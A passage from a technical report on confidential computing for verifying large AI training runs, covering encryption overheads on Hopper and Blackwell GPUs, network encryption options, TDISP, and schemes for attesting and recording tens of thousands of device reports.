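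Adding GPUs to the ring hardly increases the total encryption overhead if the overhead is fixed per byte, but increases it almost in proportion to the number of GPUs if it is fixed per message.

On Blackwell, encryption also prevents NVSwitches from adding up the GPUs' data. Without encryption, each GPU can send its data to the switch once and get the total back, but the switch can't add encrypted data. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, explain that the GPUs then fall back on exchanges such as the ring and do the additions themselves. They believe Hopper can still add data in the switch because the switch is trusted in its confidential mode. But NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes list the programming functions for multicast, which in-switch addition relies on, as unsupported in Hopper's eight-GPU mode too, so Hopper's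 advantage is uncertain.

### The first estimates used emulated encryption

Early results suggested that encrypted links would make training on several GPUs too slow to be practical. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the time per training step for six small models trained with data parallelism. On four GPUs, encryption made steps 8.68 times slower on average and 41.6 times slower for GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019. On eight GPUs, steps were 16 times slower on average and 81.8 times slower for GPT-2-XL.

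NVIDIA had not yet released drivers that would let several GPUs train with encrypted links, so the researchers emulated the encryption with their own AES-GCM programs, which ran on the GPUs' ordinary computing cores. To check the emulation, they compared it with a single real H100 in confidential mode. Emulated training times were within 16% of the real ones for the two image models and differed by 1.3% on average for the language models. Because this check used only one GPU, it tested the emulated path between processor and GPU but couldn't show whether the emulated encryption between GPUs was realistic.

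GPT-2-XL did so badly partly because of how PyTorch, the training software, schedules exchanges. It collects finished parts of the gradient in a buffer and starts an all-reduce each time the buffer fills, while the GPU is still computing the rest. This works well without encryption, and the exchanges took at most 2.6% of a GPT-2-XL step. But GPT-2-XL needed 142 all-reduces per step, which on four GPUs means 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 encryptions and decryptions on each GPU. ResNet-50, a small image model, needed only 60 all-reduces. GPT-2-XL also filled so much memory that each GPU could process only one training example at a time, which left little arithmetic over which to spread the encryption overhead.

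Lee and colleagues found that encryption overhead tripled when they went from two GPUs to four. That change also triples the number of encryption operations but raises the data each GPU sends by only half, so most of the overhead came from the number of operations rather than the amount of data.

Sending fewer, larger messages reduces this overhead. Enlarging the buffer cut the number of exchanges per step from 145 to 9, and each exchange took only 1.6 times as long as before. Training GPT-2-XL was then 3.03 times slower with encryption than without it on four GPUs, and 1.62 times slower on two. The four-GPU figure is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that tuning made that run 7.31 times faster, because a run that began 41.6 times slower would still be 5.7 times slower after that speedup.

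The slowdown also depended on how the GPUs exchanged data. Arranging them in a tree instead of a ring made training take 1.81 times as long on average, because the GPUs in the middle did more of the encryption while the others waited. With a method that stores only part of the model on each GPU, and so exchanges data in a different pattern, GPT-2-XL training slowed by just 21% on two GPUs.

### Measurements on real hardware

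Once NVIDIA supported encrypted links on Blackwell, researchers could measure the performance overhead directly. Amean Asad and Ansgar Grunseid did so in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They work at Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, so they have some interest in a low overhead, but their design is good. They ran each job twice on the same server with eight B200s and the same disks, and changed only whether the GPUs' confidential mode and the processor's TEE were on.

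Turning protection on made a training step for a dense model with 41 billion parameters 13% longer, from 13.95 seconds to 15.8. This run used bf16, a 16-bit number format common in training, and split each matrix multiplication across all eight GPUs. A step for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, took 11% longer with protection on. That model had about 43 billion parameters.

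Verma and Drean got higher figures from servers with eight H200s (Hopper) and eight B300s (Blackwell). They work at Tinfoil, which runs AI models inside TEEs for its customers. They report lost throughput, which understates the extra time. A server that loses 21% of its throughput takes about 27% longer to do the same work, so the table converts their results to time per step.

| Measurement | GPUs | NVLink encryption | Training job | Time per step, compared with no protection |
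|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 4 | Emulated in software | GPT-2-XL, default settings | 41.6× |
| Lee and colleagues | 4 | Emulated in software | GPT-2-XL, larger buffer | 3.03× |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | Hardware | 41B dense model, bf16 | 1.13× |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | Hardware | 41B dense model, FP8 | 1.24× |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | Hardware | 43B mixture-of-experts model | 1.11× |
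| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Hardware | Llama 3.3 70B, full fine-tuning | 1.27× |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200 | None | Gemma 4 31B, full fine-tuning | 1.22× |

Verma and Drean also tested LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that updates only a small set of added weights. It lost about 30% of its throughput on the B300s and 32% on the H200s. LoRA does less arithmetic per step but needs much of the same coordination, so fixed overhead takes up a larger share of each step. Training a frontier model from scratch is more like full fine-tuning in this respect. All of these figures come from a single run in each mode, so small differences between them don't mean much.

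### How much of the slowdown comes from encryption

Asad and Grunseid attribute the entire training slowdown to encrypted exchanges between GPUs. They are probably right that arithmetic contributes little, since Yin and Wang found that a B300 in confidential mode multiplies matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed. But the evidence that encryption itself causes the rest of the slowdown is weaker.

The percentage drops in the paper's table of NVLink speeds don't match the speeds it lists. On four B200s, encryption reduced the speed of an all-reduce from 185 to 156 gigabytes a second, a drop of about 16%, but the table gives 10%. The speed of the exchange that mixture-of-experts models rely on fell from 149 to 130 gigabytes a second, or about 13%, and the table again gives 10%.

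With the corrected figure, each exchange takes about 19% longer, so the GPUs would have to spend roughly 70% of a training step waiting on exchanges to account for the whole 13% slowdown measured for the dense model. That isn't impossible, but it suggests that something else contributes. A 10% drop in speed would make each exchange only 11% longer, which couldn't account for the whole slowdown even if the step consisted entirely of exchanges.

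The H200 results support this. Hopper doesn't encrypt NVLink, yet fine-tuning on the H200s took about 22% longer in confidential mode. Verma and Drean also timed individual exchanges, and small ones took an extra 10 to 15 microseconds on Blackwell and 9 to 13 on Hopper. They conclude that most of this delay is a fixed overhead for setting up each exchange in confidential mode, which they attribute to NVIDIA's closed firmware. Large transfers kept 89% of their normal speed on Blackwell and 94% on Hopper, and encryption may explain some of the difference between the two chips.

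Confidential mode also slows commands from the processor. Starting a piece of work on a B300 takes 26 microseconds, compared with about 7 without protection, and a training step can involve thousands of such commands. Software can reduce this delay by recording a sequence of commands once and replaying it as a unit, so part of the gap between the two groups' results may come from how well each had tuned its training software. Confidential mode disables the GPU's profiling tools, which makes it hard to find exactly what causes the slowdown.

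The oddest result is for FP8, an 8-bit format meant to speed up arithmetic. Confidential mode lengthened its training step by 24%, nearly twice the increase for bf16. Asad and Grunseid attribute this to FP8 shortening the arithmetic but not the exchanges between GPUs, so that exchanges make up a larger share of a shorter step. In their test, however, an unprotected step took longer in FP8 (14.5 seconds) than in bf16 (13.95 seconds). Confidential mode then added 3.5 seconds to the FP8 step and 1.85 to the bf16 step, even though the exchanges should have been the same size. A run that uses FP8 efficiently could have a quite different overhead, so a developer planning one should measure it first.

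Turning off NVLink encryption on Blackwell might save much less than 13%. Much of the overhead seems to come from confidential mode itself, which the verifier needs anyway if it relies on the GPU's isolation.

### Why a few GPUs can't stand in for thousands

The gap between 41.6 times and 1.13 times arises because the two experiments measured very different things. Lee and colleagues ran encryption in software on the GPU's ordinary cores, while Blackwell has dedicated encryption circuits. Their worst case also combined many small messages with hardly any arithmetic, whereas a step of the 41-billion-parameter model kept eight GPUs busy for about 14 seconds. The later figures are a much better guide to how much encryption would slow a single modern server.

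Neither result scales directly to the example run. A ring of 16,384 GPUs would need 32,766 steps for every all-reduce, so large runs use hierarchical exchanges. In a simple version, the eight GPUs in each server first add up their gradients over NVLink until each holds the server's total for one eighth of the gradient. Each GPU then combines its eighth with the matching GPUs in the other servers, over the network. Finally, the GPUs in each server share the results over NVLink. The NVLink ring never has more than eight members, however large the run, so the steep growth that Lee and colleagues measured between two and eight GPUs stops at eight, at least for NVLink.

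Training Llama 3.1 405B involved a more complicated division of work among GPUs. NVLink mainly carried tensor-parallel traffic, as in Asad and Grunseid's test of a dense model. Each GPU held about 3.2 billion weights and had to combine its gradients with those of its counterparts in the other 127 copies of the model. Those counterparts were all in other servers, so this exchange used the network.

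A 13% overhead might therefore be a fair guess for the part of the work that stays inside a server. But that part takes a different share of the time in a large run, where GPUs also wait for the network and for earlier stages of the pipeline. At many of these exchanges, the GPUs also have to wait for the slowest one, so a delay that varies between servers could slow the run by more than the average delay. Tests on one server can't measure the size of that effect.

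The network may also cause a larger slowdown. In confidential mode, these GPUs can't exchange data directly with a network card, so the data has to pass through the CPU. Lee and colleagues expect encryption by the CPU to become the main bottleneck once a run extends beyond eight GPUs.

### What the slowdown means in GPU-hours

Repeating the example run's 3.8×10^25 FLOP of training on B200s would take about 17 million GPU-hours, or 43 days on 16,384 GPUs, if each GPU performed 627 trillion operations a second. Asad and Grunseid measured that speed for their dense model without protection. The original run used slower H100s, so it would have needed more GPU-hours.

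A slowdown of 10 to 13% adds between 1.7 and 2.2 million GPU-hours. The developer could either extend the run by four to six days or finish on time by adding roughly 1,600 to 2,100 GPUs, if the work divided perfectly among them. The 27% slowdown that Verma and Drean's B300 result implies would add about 4.5 million GPU-hours, or more than 11 days.

All of these figures assume that the network between the servers costs nothing extra.

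## Carrying protection across the network between servers

Training clusters combine gradients across servers quickly because their network cards can access GPU memory directly. Confidential computing mode turns that access off.

### How training data normally leaves a server

GPUDirect RDMA provides a direct path between a GPU and another device over PCIe, the bus that connects cards to the processor (NVIDIA, *Developing a Linux Kernel Module using GPUDirect RDMA*).

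*MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs* (Inavolu and Hasan, 2026) describes an ordinary RDMA transfer. A program first registers a region of memory with the network card, which gives the card permission to use it. To send data, the program puts a short request in a queue and notifies the card, which reads the data from memory and sends it. The receiving card writes the data into registered memory without involving its server's processor. With GPUDirect, the registered memory is on the GPUs, so a gradient never passes through processor memory at either end.

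### Why confidential mode blocks the direct route

In confidential mode, the GPU treats the network card as untrusted because the machine's operator controls the card and could read any GPU memory that the card could read. The card doesn't have the keys that the GPU shares with its driver, so it can't decrypt the GPU's PCIe traffic. The processor's TEE also stops devices from reading the virtual machine's private memory.

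In its operations guide, NVIDIA (2025) lists GPUDirect RDMA among the features that its confidential computing doesn't support. Asad and Grunseid report the same restriction on Blackwell. Data for another server has to take a detour:

1. The GPU encrypts the data and writes it to a bounce buffer, an area of processor memory that devices are allowed to reach.
2. The virtual machine decrypts it into private memory.
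3. The virtual machine encrypts it again for the other server and puts it where the network card can read it.
4. The virtual machine in the other server decrypts it, then encrypts it for the receiving GPU.
5. The receiving GPU decrypts it.

One transfer can therefore involve three encryptions and three decryptions. The GPU's confidential mode does not enforce the network encryption in the third step. If the training software skips it, gradients cross the network unprotected while every GPU still passes attestation. A verifier has to check the software in the virtual machine to rule this out.

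### How much the detour might slow training

Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes a second between the processor and a B200 in confidential mode. A 400-gigabit network card can carry 50 gigabytes a second, so routing traffic through the processor leaves about a fifth of that capacity. One processor core does the encryption for each GPU. Adding threads doesn't help, and with 16 threads, transfers to the GPU slowed from 10.2 gigabytes a second to 5.4. The eight GPUs in a server can each use a different core, so the server can move about 80 gigabytes a second in total, compared with 400 for its network cards.

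The paper elsewhere gives a much lower figure, 3.5 gigabytes a second for transfers to the GPU, and doesn't explain the difference. Training also sends and receives data at the same time, so if both directions share one core, each may get only half the measured speed.

Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across servers, so any figure for the slowdown is an estimate. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, give formulas for the size of the data involved:

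- Gradient size = number of weights × bytes per value
- Activation size = number of sequences × tokens per sequence × model width × bytes per value

Activations are the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next. In Llama 3.1 405B, they consist of 16,384 values per token. For most of its training, each copy of the model processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step. At two bytes per value, the activations for one sequence take up 268 megabytes. Each GPU holds about 3.2 billion weights, and the gradient for those weights takes up 6.3 gigabytes. In a ring all-reduce across 128 copies, each GPU sends 1.98 times that amount.

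The table shows how long each GPU would spend sending data in one training step. The arithmetic in each step would take about 4 seconds on B200s running at the speed Asad and Grunseid measured without protection.

| Type of parallelism | Data sent per GPU per step | Time at 50 GB/s | Time at 10 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 1.1 GB | 0.02 s | 0.11 s |
| Data | 12.6 GB | 0.25 s | 1.26 s |
| Tensor, if it crossed servers | 237 GB | 4.7 s | 24 s |

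The pipeline figure assumes that the eight GPUs in a stage share the work of sending each activation and that each activation crosses between stages once. The tensor figure assumes four all-reduces per layer for each sequence.

Tensor parallelism would slow down most, but engineers already keep it on NVLink. Expert parallelism is a bigger practical problem. In models with many sub-networks, engineers often spread the sub-networks over several servers, so tokens have to travel out and back at every layer that uses them. The next layer can't start until the tokens return, which leaves little other work to do in the meantime. Data parallelism sends a lot of data but only once per step, and pipeline parallelism sends the least.

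For the example run, the detour would add about 1.1 seconds to each step, lengthening it by roughly a quarter, if the GPUs did nothing else while they waited. At 3.5 gigabytes a second, a step would take almost twice as long as without the detour. These delays would add to the slowdown inside each server.

Good training software could hide some of the delay by overlapping these exchanges with computation. Confidential mode makes this overlap harder because it forces the program to wait for copies between GPU and processor. In Asad and Grunseid's inference tests, this waiting reduced a single GPU's throughput by 34 to 39%. Moving the copies to a separate thread removed nearly all of the loss on another model. Nobody has published a comparable test for gradients. A developer could also put more tokens in each step and so combine gradients less often, although very large steps make training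 less efficient.

On Hopper, the detour would also use up Protected PCIe's limited encryption keys faster, because each GPU in the example run would send more than 12 petabytes through that channel. The operator would probably have to restart and re-attest servers more often.

### How TDISP would restore direct transfers

The proposed remedy is to admit the network card to the trusted hardware. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) is an industry standard for admitting PCIe devices to a confidential virtual machine. Wu (2022), in *Exploring IO Support for Virtualization Based Trusted Execution Environment*, presents it as a way to avoid the extra encryption and copying that shared buffers require. A complete direct route would work as follows:

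1. Trusted firmware on the processor opens an authenticated session with the GPU. The two set up Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE), which encrypts the PCIe link and detects tampering.
2. The host assigns the GPU to the virtual machine, and the GPU locks its configuration. If anyone changes a protected setting afterwards, the GPU leaves the trusted state.
3. The virtual machine checks the GPU's identity, firmware and configuration. If it accepts them, the processor lets the GPU use the virtual machine's private memory directly.
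4. The virtual machine repeats this process with the network card.
5. The network card reads the gradient from GPU memory over a protected PCIe path, encrypts it and sends it.
6. The card in the other server decrypts it and writes it directly to its own GPU, which has gone through the same checks.

AMD's processor support for TDISP is called SEV Trusted I/O, and AMD says that direct access to private memory can improve performance. The GPU and the network card also have to support TDISP, and Nertney and Mandakolathur write that any PCIe switch between the processor and the GPU has to let IDE traffic through.

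According to their 2025 white paper, Blackwell GPUs can use TDISP with a compatible processor, firmware and driver. That would remove the bounce buffers between processor and GPU, but it wouldn't restore GPUDirect RDMA unless the network card could use TDISP too. In June 2026 Asad and Grunseid still described this as a future possibility, because the necessary hardware and driver support wasn't shipping for their system.

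TDISP also increases what a verifier has to trust. When data takes the detour, the network card handles only encrypted data, provided the virtual machine encrypts it. With direct transfers, the card handles unencrypted gradients and could alter them before encrypting them. The virtual machine also controls which cards are admitted, so the verifier has to check that the prover's software rejects unapproved ones.

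### Encrypting traffic between network cards

IDE protects data only as far as the network card. RDMA bypasses the operating system, where ordinary encryption software runs, so the card itself has to encrypt traffic between servers. Otherwise, as Inavolu and Hasan point out, someone who taps the cable or controls a switch could read the traffic.

Ethernet offers four main options. MACsec protects individual Ethernet links, while IPsec protects internet packets from one end of the route to the other. Google designed PSP to do a similar job to IPsec for very large numbers of connections. Ultra Ethernet, an industry standard for AI and supercomputing networks, includes an optional security layer.

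| Option | Speed | Keys | Where plaintext appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACsec | Full link speed with suitable hardware | One set per protected link | Both cards, and every router on the way |
| IPsec | Full link speed if the card's encryption hardware can keep up | Separate keys for each pair of cards, in each direction | Both cards |
| PSP | Designed for encryption hardware in the card | One per connection and direction, but the receiving card derives them from a master key instead of storing them | Both cards |
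| Ultra Ethernet security layer | Designed for full link speed, on new hardware | Can use one group secret for a whole job, from which the cards derive working keys | Both cards |

All four can use AES-GCM, so their speed depends more on the card's encryption circuits than on the protocol. They differ more in their keys and in who can read the traffic.

MACsec is the simplest to manage, but routers have to decrypt each packet to see where to send it. The prover owns the routers and could use one to read or alter gradients. IPsec avoids this but needs more keys. If every one of 16,384 cards communicated with every other, there would be about 134 million pairs, and each card would need keys for 32,766 one-way connections. A real run needs far fewer. A card that exchanges data with two neighbours in a ring and two in the pipeline needs keys for eight connections. Expert parallelism needs more,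 because each GPU exchanges tokens with many others.

A group secret is easier to distribute, but anyone who extracts it from one card can impersonate any member of the group. For a verifier worried about a hidden 129th copy of the model, separate keys limit the damage from a single compromised card.

InfiniBand has fewer options. Its standard partition keys separate groups of machines, but they are labels sent unencrypted, so they don't protect the data. IPsec can protect ordinary IP traffic carried over InfiniBand, but not native RDMA. The safest assumption is that data still has to detour through the virtual machine to be encrypted before it reaches the network card.

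Inavolu and Hasan built a working version of the MACsec option on data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processors and operating systems. The DPU encrypts each packet just before it leaves the server, so data travels between the host and the DPU as plaintext. Their slides show a standard bandwidth-testing program running over the encrypted connection, but give no speeds and don't include GPU training.

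Their system also lets a cluster manager assign jobs only to servers that advertise encrypted RDMA. This helps an honest operator avoid mistakes. But each server's own software reports what the server can do, so a verifier would need signed evidence that encryption was on.

### What a network card or DPU can attest

Network cards can produce device reports much as GPUs do. NVIDIA's attestation guide for network devices describes a process that uses SPDM, a standard protocol for querying a device's identity and measurements, and reference values in a standard format called CoRIM. NVIDIA provides the certificates through a public web service.

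As with a GPU, a valid report doesn't show which other devices the card communicates with. It also doesn't show by itself that the card encrypts its traffic with them. A verifier also needs evidence that the encryption keys went only to cards in attested servers. Otherwise, an attested card could keep an encrypted connection to a hidden cluster.

Using a DPU raises the question of who controls its software. The cloud provider Lambda runs NVIDIA's BlueField DPUs in a mode that blocks access from the server's operating system. Its customers can use the server's trusted platform module to attest the rest of the software. The restricted mode protects the network from customers, but not from a prover that owns the data centre, because that prover also controls the DPUs.

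BlueField Astra, which NVIDIA announced for the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the DPU's control to the network that joins the GPUs. A BlueField-4 DPU connects directly to each ConnectX-9 network card in its part of the rack. It configures and monitors the cards and sets rules about which machines they may communicate with. The cards enforce these rules in hardware, and software on the server can't change them. Gradients still travel through the ConnectX-9 cards rather than through the DPU.

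That could help show that the attested chips are the ones working together. If the DPU allowed connections only between approved servers, a 129th copy of the model couldn't join through those cards. But NVIDIA designed Astra for cloud providers, who write the rules and can change them. A verifier would need to attest the DPU's software, see the rules it was enforcing and learn of any changes. NVIDIA says Astra gives providers clearer audit trails, but its description includes no signed record for an outside party.

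NVIDIA is still adding to these products. *AI networking adds security* (Albertson, 2026) reports that in November the company introduced Scale-In, which uses BlueField-4 and its DOCA software to secure large AI data centres.

### Whether Vera Rubin restores direct transfers

NVIDIA's current public documents don't establish that its confidential computing protection extends between racks. The company's Confidential AI Solutions page describes protection within a single Vera Rubin rack and doesn't mention GPUDirect RDMA or any protected connection between racks. NVIDIA's platform page lists InfiniBand and Ethernet for connecting racks, but doesn't extend its confidential computing claim to them. The BlueField Astra announcement doesn't mention direct transfers in confidential mode either.

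A protected rack would let tensor parallelism and much of expert parallelism stay on encrypted NVLink among 72 GPUs instead of eight. But 16,384 GPUs would fill 228 racks, and gradients would have to cross between them. NVIDIA's planned data centre with Noetra Corp. would have 27,500 Rubin GPUs, enough for about 382 racks.

Faster network cards also increase the bandwidth lost to any detour. ConnectX-9 provides 1.6 terabits (200 gigabytes) a second per GPU, according to the cloud company Spheron. A path limited to 10 gigabytes a second would use a twentieth of that. Vera processors connect to Rubin GPUs over a faster link than PCIe, so the old limit may not apply, but NVIDIA hasn't published a speed for confidential transfers between racks.

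Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that NVIDIA, in its most recent expansion of confidential computing, announced support in October for the Grace Blackwell NVL72 rack and for eight-GPU Rubin servers. The container release notes list neither, so some customers may have access to larger units than those notes suggest. NVIDIA also introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets a model developer run protected work on a dedicated server and manage the server's software directly. The article doesn't say whether either change allows direct transfers between servers.

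### The largest published training jobs

No published training run appears to have used attested GPUs in more than one server. The largest published tests of training in confidential mode, by Asad and Grunseid and by Verma and Drean, each used eight GPUs, and neither group was testing attestation itself. A run the size of Llama 3.1 405B would need 2,048 times as many GPUs. AI companies may have run larger tests privately.

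A test with two eight-GPU servers would answer several open questions. Researchers could train the same model with protection on and off, measure the speed of the detour with data moving in both directions at once, and see how much of the delay the software can hide. They could then try to connect a third, unattested server and check whether the other two reject its gradients.

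## Combining thousands of device reports and keeping them current

A verifier that attests a whole run has to combine tens of thousands of device reports into one record of which machines are training the model. It also has to update that record throughout the run as servers fail and the operator replaces them.

### How many reports one round produces

Each of the example run's 2,048 servers produces 21 reports: one from each of its eight GPUs, four NVSwitches and eight network cards, and one signed by the processor's TEE. A complete set for the run, called a round, contains 43,008 reports. Hourly rounds over 54 days, the period for which Meta published failure data on Llama 3.1 405B, would produce about 56 million reports.

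Intel's and NVIDIA's public guides don't appear to give the size of a report or the time needed to check one, so any estimate rests on assumptions. If a report and its certificates total 10 kilobytes, a round comes to about 430 megabytes and the full 54 days to about 560 gigabytes, which fits on one disk. If each check takes a tenth of a second, a round takes 72 minutes on one processor core and just over a minute on 64. A verifier with a few ordinary servers would keep up even if the real figures were several times higher.

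The chipmakers' online services could be a tighter limit. With eight GPUs per request, hourly rounds would send Intel a request every 1.8 seconds, or 2.7 million over the 54 days. Intel warns that NVIDIA, which checks the GPU evidence, may throttle requests without an NVIDIA access key. A verifier that runs its own checking software avoids most of this traffic.

### Checking every report directly

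In the simplest arrangement, the verifier challenges every device and checks every answer itself. It trusts the chipmakers' keys and reference values, as it would for a single GPU, but doesn't rely on any device to check another.

However, a valid report isn't enough to admit a device to the run. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, has published a general architecture for attestation as RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023). The document gives the example of a company that wants only its own laptops on its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. A verifier likewise needs a list of the chips enrolled in the run, so that it can reject a genuine H100 that isn't on the list.

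The architecture also allows a verifier to store the keys of individual devices instead of accepting any key that the manufacturer has certified. Inspectors could record each GPU's public key when the GPU arrives at the data centre. They would still depend on NVIDIA, which made the keys, but NVIDIA could no longer help a prover add a fake GPU later by certifying a new key.

After checking a round of reports, the verifier can commit to all of them with a Merkle tree. It hashes each report, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until it has a single hash, called the root. Changing any report would change the root. To prove that a report belonged to the round, someone needs the report and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree. For 43,008 reports that is 16 hashes, or 512 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes. Another state's inspectors could then check a disputed GPU's report without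 downloading the whole round.

The root fixes only the contents of the round. A prover could build an equally valid tree from 43,008 forged reports, or leave out the reports of machines it wanted to hide, so someone still has to check the reports and compare them with the list of members.

### Letting one device answer for a server

RFC 9334 uses the term "composite device" for a machine whose parts each produce their own evidence. A verifier can trust the machine only after assessing all the parts. The standard example is a large network router with many slots, only one of which can communicate with the outside. That slot, the lead attester, collects evidence from the others, adds its own evidence about how the parts fit together, and sends everything to the verifier.

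In a GPU server, software in the confidential virtual machine can act as the lead, as it does in *C8s*.

The architecture leaves open whether the lead only forwards evidence or also assesses it. *Taxonomy of Composite Attesters* (Richardson, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026) separates the two cases. If the lead only forwards evidence, the verifier deals with 2,048 servers instead of 43,008 devices, but it still checks every report. If the lead checks its members and signs a summary, the verifier checks only 2,048 summaries. With one lead per Vera Rubin rack, a run of 16,384 GPUs would need 228 leads.

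The verifier has to trust a lead much more if it summarises reports instead of forwarding them. A lead that forwards reports can withhold them or misdescribe the server's layout, but it can't forge a GPU's signature, whereas one that summarises them can pass a GPU that failed. The verifier therefore has to know what checking software the lead runs, which reference values and policy it applies, and whether its TEE is intact. A prover that broke one processor's TEE could falsify the results for all 21 devices in that server.

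Richardson and colleagues add that the verifier should check whether the server has the right number of parts and whether they are properly attached, because a server can be untrustworthy even if each part is sound. Their March draft didn't settle how to bind the parts' evidence together, or what to do when several verifiers each supply a nonce. In August they replaced the draft with a pointer to an IETF working group's wiki. *Remote Attestation with Multiple Verifiers* (Deshpande, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes ways for several verifiers to assess one complex system together. Several verifiers are already involved when Intel checks the processor and NVIDIA checks the GPUs.

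### Letting devices check one another

Researchers have also studied how large groups of small devices, such as sensors or robots, can attest themselves collectively. This is called swarm attestation. Asokan, Brasser and colleagues (2015), in *SEDA*, presented the first such scheme, which works as follows:

1. Before deployment, a trusted operator gives each device a signing key and a certificate for its approved software. Neighbouring devices exchange certificates and agree on a shared key.
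2. The verifier sends a nonce to any one device. That device asks its neighbours to attest, they ask theirs, and each device treats the first one that asked it as its parent. The requests form a tree.
3. Each device measures its own software and sends the result to its parent, using their shared key to authenticate it. The parent compares the result with the approved measurement.
4. Each parent counts the devices below it and the number that passed, and sends both totals up the tree.
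5. The first device signs the final totals. The verifier accepts if every device it expected was present and passed.

The verifier has to know in advance how many devices there should be. A device that doesn't answer counts as a failure, and a session number prevents any device from counting twice.

Devices at the same level of the tree work in parallel, so the time needed grows with the tree's height, which is roughly the logarithm of the number of devices. Asokan and colleagues simulated up to a million devices and found the scheme much faster than attesting each one separately. But they designed it for very weak hardware. On one of their two test platforms, an 8-megahertz chip, they estimated that a single signature would take 57 seconds, so their scheme avoids nearly all signatures. Avoiding them matters far less for a verifier checking reports from GPU servers.

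The drawback is that the verifier has to trust the checking code on every device. SEDA assumes that the operator is honest and that attackers can change a device's software but can't physically tamper with it. But in a training run, the operator is the prover and owns the chips. If the operator extracted the keys from one device, it could report any totals it liked for the devices below that one in the tree. If that device were the root, the operator could falsify the whole result. The verifier can make this harder by choosing the root at random each time.

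Some later designs are even more fragile. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 40 schemes. In one, SIMPLE+, all the devices share two keys with the verifier, so an attacker who captures one device can impersonate all the others. *SANA*, from 2016, gives each device its own key and combines the signatures into one that anyone can check, and the check takes the same time however many devices signed. This would suit a treaty with several inspectorates, but NVIDIA would have to add the new signature scheme to its GPUs.

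Trees also work poorly when the set of working devices changes. *Remote Attestation* (2021), a literature review, notes that rebuilding a tree as devices join and leave adds a lot of overhead. If a device near the top fails during a round, the verifier loses its results and those of every device below it.

| Method | What the verifier checks each round | What it has to trust besides the chipmakers | What one compromised device can falsify |
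|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier checks everything | 43,008 reports | No other device's judgement | Its own report |
| Lead forwards reports | 43,008 reports, from 2,048 servers | The lead's account of the layout | The layout of one server |
| Lead signs a summary | 2,048 summaries | The lead's TEE, checking software and policy | Results for 21 devices |
| Devices check one another | One summary | The checking code and keys on every device | Everything below it in the tree, or the whole result |

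At this scale, the work saved doesn't justify the extra trust. A verifier with the resources to inspect a frontier training run can check 43,008 reports itself and use the leads only to collect them.

SEDA's certificate check between neighbouring devices would still be useful. When two devices become neighbours, they check each other's certificates before agreeing on a key. Servers in a training run could do the same before exchanging gradients, and each could sign a statement of the keys it was using. The verifier would then have evidence about the connections between attested machines as well as the machines themselves.

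### What one false report can change

A verifier that only counts the healthy sensors in a factory can tolerate an occasional false report, because one in 43,008 changes the count by about 0.002%. Asokan and colleagues suggest checking only a random sample. For swarms of more than 100,000 devices, they calculate that a sample of about 9% estimates the state of the whole swarm to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence.

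GPUs in a training run compute jointly, so a single bad one matters more. Because the copies of the model add up their gradients, a GPU running the wrong program can change its share of the weights, one 128th of the model, in every copy. All later training steps then start from the changed weights.

Accidental faults suggest how far damage from a few servers can spread. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma et al., 2026) describes a training job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs. Numerical errors interrupted it 37 times, and engineers traced all 37 to seven servers. In one case, 32 of the model's 2 trillion weights suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. Even though the operator was trying to find the cause of such errors, it took several hours to several days. A prover that secretly added useful gradients would cause no such jump.

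To bring in a hidden copy of the model, the prover would need an entry point for each of the 128 parts of the gradient, which sixteen servers with false reports would provide. Those servers could first add up the gradients from many hidden copies, because an all-reduce doesn't limit how much data goes into one member's contribution. In principle, false reports from less than 1% of the servers could therefore hide more computing than the declared run contains.

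Sampling is risky for the same reason. A 9% sample would almost certainly include at least one of 128 bad GPUs, but it would miss a single bad GPU 91% of the time.

### What the run record should contain

The run record is the signed history of the run's devices and training. RFC 9334 describes evidence and results, but it doesn't define a record that follows thousands of devices for months. To support the claim that the attested chips were the ones working together, each round's entry would need at least these fields:

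| Field | Contents | What it helps the verifier detect |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Every device's unique identifier and the Merkle root of the reports | Missing, duplicate or unenrolled devices |
| Topology | The GPUs, switches and network cards in each server, the connections between servers, and each GPU's place in the job | An extra GPU or an undeclared copy of the model |
| Keys | A signed statement of the public keys that each device uses to set up protected connections | A connection to a machine that never attested |
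| Software | Firmware and driver versions, and hashes of the virtual machine and training program | Outdated firmware or a changed program |
| Time | The verifier's random value for the round, and when each report arrived | Replayed or late reports |
| Previous round | A hash of the last entry, with a list of devices that have since joined or left | Deleted, inserted or rewritten rounds |

Some of these fields have stronger evidence than others. The GPUs sign their own identifiers and firmware measurements, but the training software decides which GPU does which part of the job. The topology field is therefore only as reliable as the verifier's evidence about that software.

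The hashes form a chain, so if the prover changed an entry from the second week, its hash would no longer match the one in the next entry. The prover could try to rebuild every later entry too, so the verifier should keep its own copy of each hash as it arrives. The hashes for 1,296 hourly rounds take up only about 41 kilobytes.

The verifier should also make sure that somebody keeps the original reports. If NVIDIA revokes a GPU's certificate in the sixth week because its key leaked in the third, the verifier can't work out from a stored "pass" which rounds are now doubtful. The record also needs commitments to the weights and training steps to connect the machines to a particular model.

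### How fresh a report is

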